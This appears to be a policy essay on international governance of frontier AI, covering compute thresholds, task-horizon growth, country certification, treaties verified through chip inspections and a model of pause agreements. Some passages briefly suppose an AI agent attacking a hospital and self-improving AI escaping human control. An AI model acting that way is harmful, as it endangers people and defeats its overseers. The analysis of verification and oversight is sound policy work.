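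A developer that helps write a hacking test may also know how to pass it, and could train its next model on similar tasks. The NSA had comparable influence at ISO, where it got its own random number generator into a standard. A committee can keep some test tasks secret to prevent this, but outsiders must then trust the people who hold them. ISO's experts did not trust the NSA in this way when it proposed its Simon and Speck ciphers.

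### Limits on training, release and use

Governments could restrain a dangerous model by limiting its training, release or use. A limit on training would stop developers from building certain models. The nearest precedent is the matching controls on chipmaking tools, since the largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips and few companies can make them. A limit on release would keep a finished model, or its weights, from some or all users, as the encryption controls tried to do with software. A limit on use would forbid particular acts, such as attacking a hospital, whoever owns the model. The ITU's rule against jamming works this way, but Russia's conduct in the Baltic shows that a state can break it.

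A limit on biological assistance is probably the easiest place to start, although vaccine researchers would need exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons, and hardly any government would gain if a terrorist group got help with a pathogen. A safeguard against that may be worth having whatever other countries do, as the landmine ban was for countries with no plans to lay mines. Hacking divides governments more. Many want to break into foreign networks themselves, so a government that restrains its own laboratories may face an opponent that has not. The 2013 controls on hacking tools also showed how hard it is to write a definition that stops attackers without restricting defenders.

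### How AI differs from the older technologies

The small number of frontier developers makes agreement easier. The encryption controls had to contend with every skilled programmer in the world, while only a company that can afford an enormous data centre can build a frontier model. This advantage shrinks once the model exists. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running an advanced model takes far less computing than creating one, so many more people could use a stolen or published copy than could have built it.

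Model weights can be copied as easily as encryption software, and a government cannot recall them after a theft. Export controls on machine tools leave more room for correction, because a government that approves one bad shipment can refuse the next. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) can keep urging a country to stop jamming because each day of jamming is a new breach, whereas a leak of weights is a single event that later pressure cannot undo.

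Developers also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. They learn this by testing it afterwards, whereas an exporter can read a cipher's key length from its design. Users may discover more abilities by giving the model tools or training it further. An entry on a control list has to describe an item before anyone applies to export it, which is hard to do for abilities nobody has found yet.

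A military exemption would be harder to apply to AI than to radio, because the same model can serve civilians and armies. The ITU's exemption for military radio, Article 48, works tolerably because a naval transmitter is a separate object from a broadcasting station. Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal any AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expect progress on arms control to be slower and hope civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for it. But a government could place a training run under its defence ministry and turn inspectors away, much as some governments invoked Article 48 to end an inquiry into their satellite frequencies.

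### The problem of pace

METR measures AI progress by task horizon, the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) over a negotiating cycle of n months.

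| Cycle | Months | Doublings | Growth in task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar's yearly plenary | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| From the American quantum controls to the EU's matching list | 14 | 3.9 | 15 times |
| ITU Plenipotentiary Conference | 48 | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |

The best public models reached about 27 hours in METR's tests. Ten times that is about seven weeks of full-time work, which is at least imaginable. Ten thousand times 27 hours is roughly 140 years of full-time work, too long for METR to pay anyone to attempt for comparison. These figures are not a forecast.

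The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, if it were 10% shorter or longer, growth over four years could be anywhere from about 4,500-fold to 29,000-fold. One kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that equals only about four months of growth at the reported pace.

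A harder objection is that benchmarks may overstate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, models would reach any given task length in real work about 18 months later than the benchmarks suggest. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay and give regulators more time, though not necessarily enough for a four-year cycle.

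If delegates want to forbid models above a certain task horizon, they have to set the limit at ten times today's best for it to stay above ordinary models for a year. For it to last four years, they would have to set it at 10,000 times today's best, and it would restrain nobody for most of that period. A body that meets rarely can avoid this by agreeing on a procedure and leaving the number to a smaller group. ITU members did this when they left each navigation system's share of the 2003 limit to regular meetings.

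Another remedy is an expiry date, like the one on Wassenaar's 64-bit limit for mass-market software. An expiry date suits a limit that is likely to become too strict, but it is riskier for a safety limit because any member that wants to escape the rule only has to wait for it to expire.

### Compute thresholds and key lengths

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so several governments have based rules on the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act and the abandoned American control on model weights both set such a threshold. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring licences for developers who exceed a level such as 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The two figures are consistent, since 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running nonstop at full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. They would need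 nearly four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and more than three years to reach the American one of 10²⁶.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI in their rules. Fifteen of those use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a number.

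A compute threshold has the same appeal as the old key-length limits on encryption. A company can check a single number before it acts, and officials don't have to argue about intentions. Both kinds of limit go out of date, but a compute threshold does so in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, much as ordinary encryption came to exceed the 56-bit limit. Meanwhile, better methods let developers build the same ability with less computing. If they needed only a third as much each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years and fall below the EU's threshold. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to adjust their figure for this reason.

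Compute is also a looser measure than key length, because a tenfold increase in training does not produce a known increase in skill at designing a pathogen. A finished model can also gain ability from tools and further training not included in the original count. A buyer cannot verify the figure by examining the model, so regulators would have to check the developer's records against those of the data centre. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must run tests and report to a regulator, but a poor way to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

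### Five proposals

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed very different ways to govern dangerous frontier AI capabilities internationally. The proposals differ most in who could block them and how breaches would be detected.

| Proposal | Who could block it | Who could leave | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use existing standards bodies | At ISO and IEC, national bodies with more than a quarter of the votes | Anyone, since the standards are voluntary | Auditors and customers, who see little of a laboratory's internal work |
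| Certify whole countries | Governments with large AI markets, by refusing to require certificates | Any member willing to lose trade | Audits of national regulators; reports from data centres |
| Start with a small group | Any founding member | Any founder; later developers need never join | Joint tests and direct contact between agencies |
| Make a binding treaty | The United States or China, by staying out | Any party, openly or in secret | Inspections, records of chips, intelligence |
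| Keep international bodies out | Nobody abroad | Partners in any informal arrangement | No common rule to breach; each government relies on its own agencies |

### Work through the existing standards bodies

Peter Cihon, then a researcher affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for governing AI through international standards in Cihon (2019), *Standards for AI Governance*. According to the Institute's summary, standards could build trust between countries and between competing laboratories, keep attention on safety, and let laboratories share information about threats and remedies without giving away everything that would help a rival catch up. In an essay that July, Cihon added that states had already written standards into treaties, regulations and procurement contracts. A voluntary standard can therefore acquire legal force later without a new international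 negotiation.

The approach has produced some shared vocabulary. The 2026 study of middle powers found that almost all of them address the same four functions, using similar terms from a small set of international reference documents, but differ on nearly everything else. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted that people often disagree about what "standards" for frontier safety means, and that international work had mostly served market efficiency and ethical concerns.

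Cihon also named the main weakness, that markets push companies to adopt standards for what they sell but not for basic research or other work far from any sale. This limit has become more important since 2019. OpenAI now describes building an automated AI researcher as one of its goals, and such a system could do its most important work inside the company before any customer asks for certification. Standards bodies could still supply the test methods, but a government would have to make the tests compulsory.

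### Certify countries and tie trade to the certificate

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for licensing frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres, and audit whether each country's regulator enforces those standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries.

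Aviation provides a model for international AI standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it can't ground them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the EU have similar rules, so governments have a commercial reason to satisfy the auditors. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that agreements tied to trade were more likely to achieve their aims.

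A stricter version would require a country to write the trade ban into its own law to earn a certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a partner because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, punishment would happen automatically unless a government made a political effort to stop it. But the arrangement would be fragile, because if one or a few large markets left, others could drop the requirement in turn.

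The plan would help protect laboratories' secrets, because only the national regulator would deal with the laboratories and foreign inspectors would not see their methods. Trager and colleagues were concerned that states with less advanced industries might use an international inspectorate to learn secrets, as some are thought to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the plan would also make breaches harder to detect, because auditors would assess only the regulator, which may share its laboratories' interests.

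Customs officers would have a harder job than aviation officials, because an aircraft arrives with a registration number, while nothing about a machine part shows whether its designer used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is difficult to control and expect export rules to evolve. The plan could work for chips and for access to AI services, which are easier to trace to a company.

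The larger difficulty with the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed is political. Aviation rules spread because the United States, which has one of the largest markets, enforces them. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would regulate at home first and then help to found the organisation. If the United States refuses to take part, the other members would have to shut out American AI for certification to have any effect, and many of their own companies depend on American AI.

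### Start with a few states and widen the group

Trager and colleagues also suggested starting with a smaller group that is ready to go ahead. It could agree sooner, and its existence might persuade others to join a broader arrangement, since they would otherwise face rules they had no part in writing. OpenAI has similarly proposed a US-led mechanism that links national and international standards for frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, notes that the proposal also covers AI that improves itself, and that it appeared shortly before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council. OpenAI would benefit from rules written in its home country, but its argument for US leadership doesn't depend on that, because the United States has the laboratories, much of the testing expertise and the leverage over chips.

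In past cases, small groups have done best when they already controlled what they needed, as the owners of GPS and Galileo did. For frontier AI, that group would have to include the United States and China. The United States and its allies could harmonise tests and share reports, but a limit on training that they agreed among themselves would not bind China. A limit agreed without the United States would not bind American laboratories. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that on 21 September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that they wanted the safety measures to be binding. President Trump rejected international control the next day, so the laboratories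 with many of the strongest models would have remained outside.

Countries without frontier laboratories have their own objection. Pakistan supported slower development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Founders could answer this by offering something in return for restraint. Trager and colleagues wanted an international organisation to spread safe technology and its benefits, and to provide monitoring to countries that could not afford their own. Without such an offer, a country that develops a frontier model later would have little reason to accept the founders' rules, and the founders would have to bargain with it separately.

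### Make a binding treaty with verification

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly in September 2026 for a UN convention on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much stricter treaty, under which a coalition would restrict AI training and the research that feeds into it. The paper uses "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability, unlike recent US documents. The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. To judge this, members might look for strong controls on misuse and a long record of solving alignment problems (making models reliably do what people intend). The coalition would begin with transparency and confidence-building and reach the full agreement in stages, because governments lack the political will for it today.

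The best argument for binding limits is the size of the potential harm. If an uncontrolled model could endanger everyone, a limit that the leading developers may ignore is not much use. Supporters also point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. Encryption is a less encouraging precedent, since source code could leave the United States in a printed book. AI research is closer to encryption than to nuclear physics, because people can share an idea for a better training method without any rare material, although testing it at scale requires chips.

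Verification would therefore depend mainly on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement secretly. It argues that inspectors should aim to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that takes three months in an open data centre would then take about 25 years in hiding. But if the hidden computing power doubled every year, the run would finish in a little over four years, and sooner if training methods improved.

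*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier development. The country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn, so the leader stays ahead longer than its initial lead suggests. Either country might cheat, and each pays for monitoring. In the model, a pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Growth in computing makes a pause harder to sustain over time, because a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other country less time to respond.

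In Gan's worked example, the pause can hold through month 18.9. If both countries also do matched safety research that they can verify, it can hold to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on assumed values, so they are a poor guide to when a real agreement would fail. The example is more useful for its implication that parties would need to tighten inspection as computing grows. Even the longest of these periods is much shorter than the interval between ITU conferences, so a treaty would need a standing group with authority to revise its inspections. Governments that insist on consensus would be reluctant to create one.

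### Keep international bodies out

The United States made the opposite case in 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington meeting on supply chains. The declaration favours partnerships among free-market economies and "innovation sovereignty", Helberg's term for a country's ability to contribute to new technology without building every part of it at home. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle something he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

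This position has some force because international bodies are slow and divided. A rule on AI could be out of date before a consensus body adopted it, and fixing it could take as long as fixing the wording on hacking tools did. International rules might also hold back only the countries that obey them. The United States can change its own chip controls in months without other countries' agreement, and a government that distrusts its rivals may prefer that to a treaty it can't verify.

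However, American controls apply to chips and American companies, and a government cannot license a model that a foreign laboratory trains on other hardware. National action also gives a foreign hospital no one to contact when an American AI agent attacks it. Some of the companies that the policy is meant to protect want more. Xinhua reported that several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, citing self-improving AI and the possibility of losing control of it. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while the United States refuses such oversight, so China's willingness to accept inspections remains untested.

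The United States could block any worldwide limit on frontier models by refusing to accept it, but it could not stop other governments from agreeing on tests and terms. The American National Standards Institute has one vote among many at ISO, and companies that sell in Europe have to meet European law wherever they train their models. If the United States stayed out of these negotiations, its developers could end up using test methods that other countries wrote.
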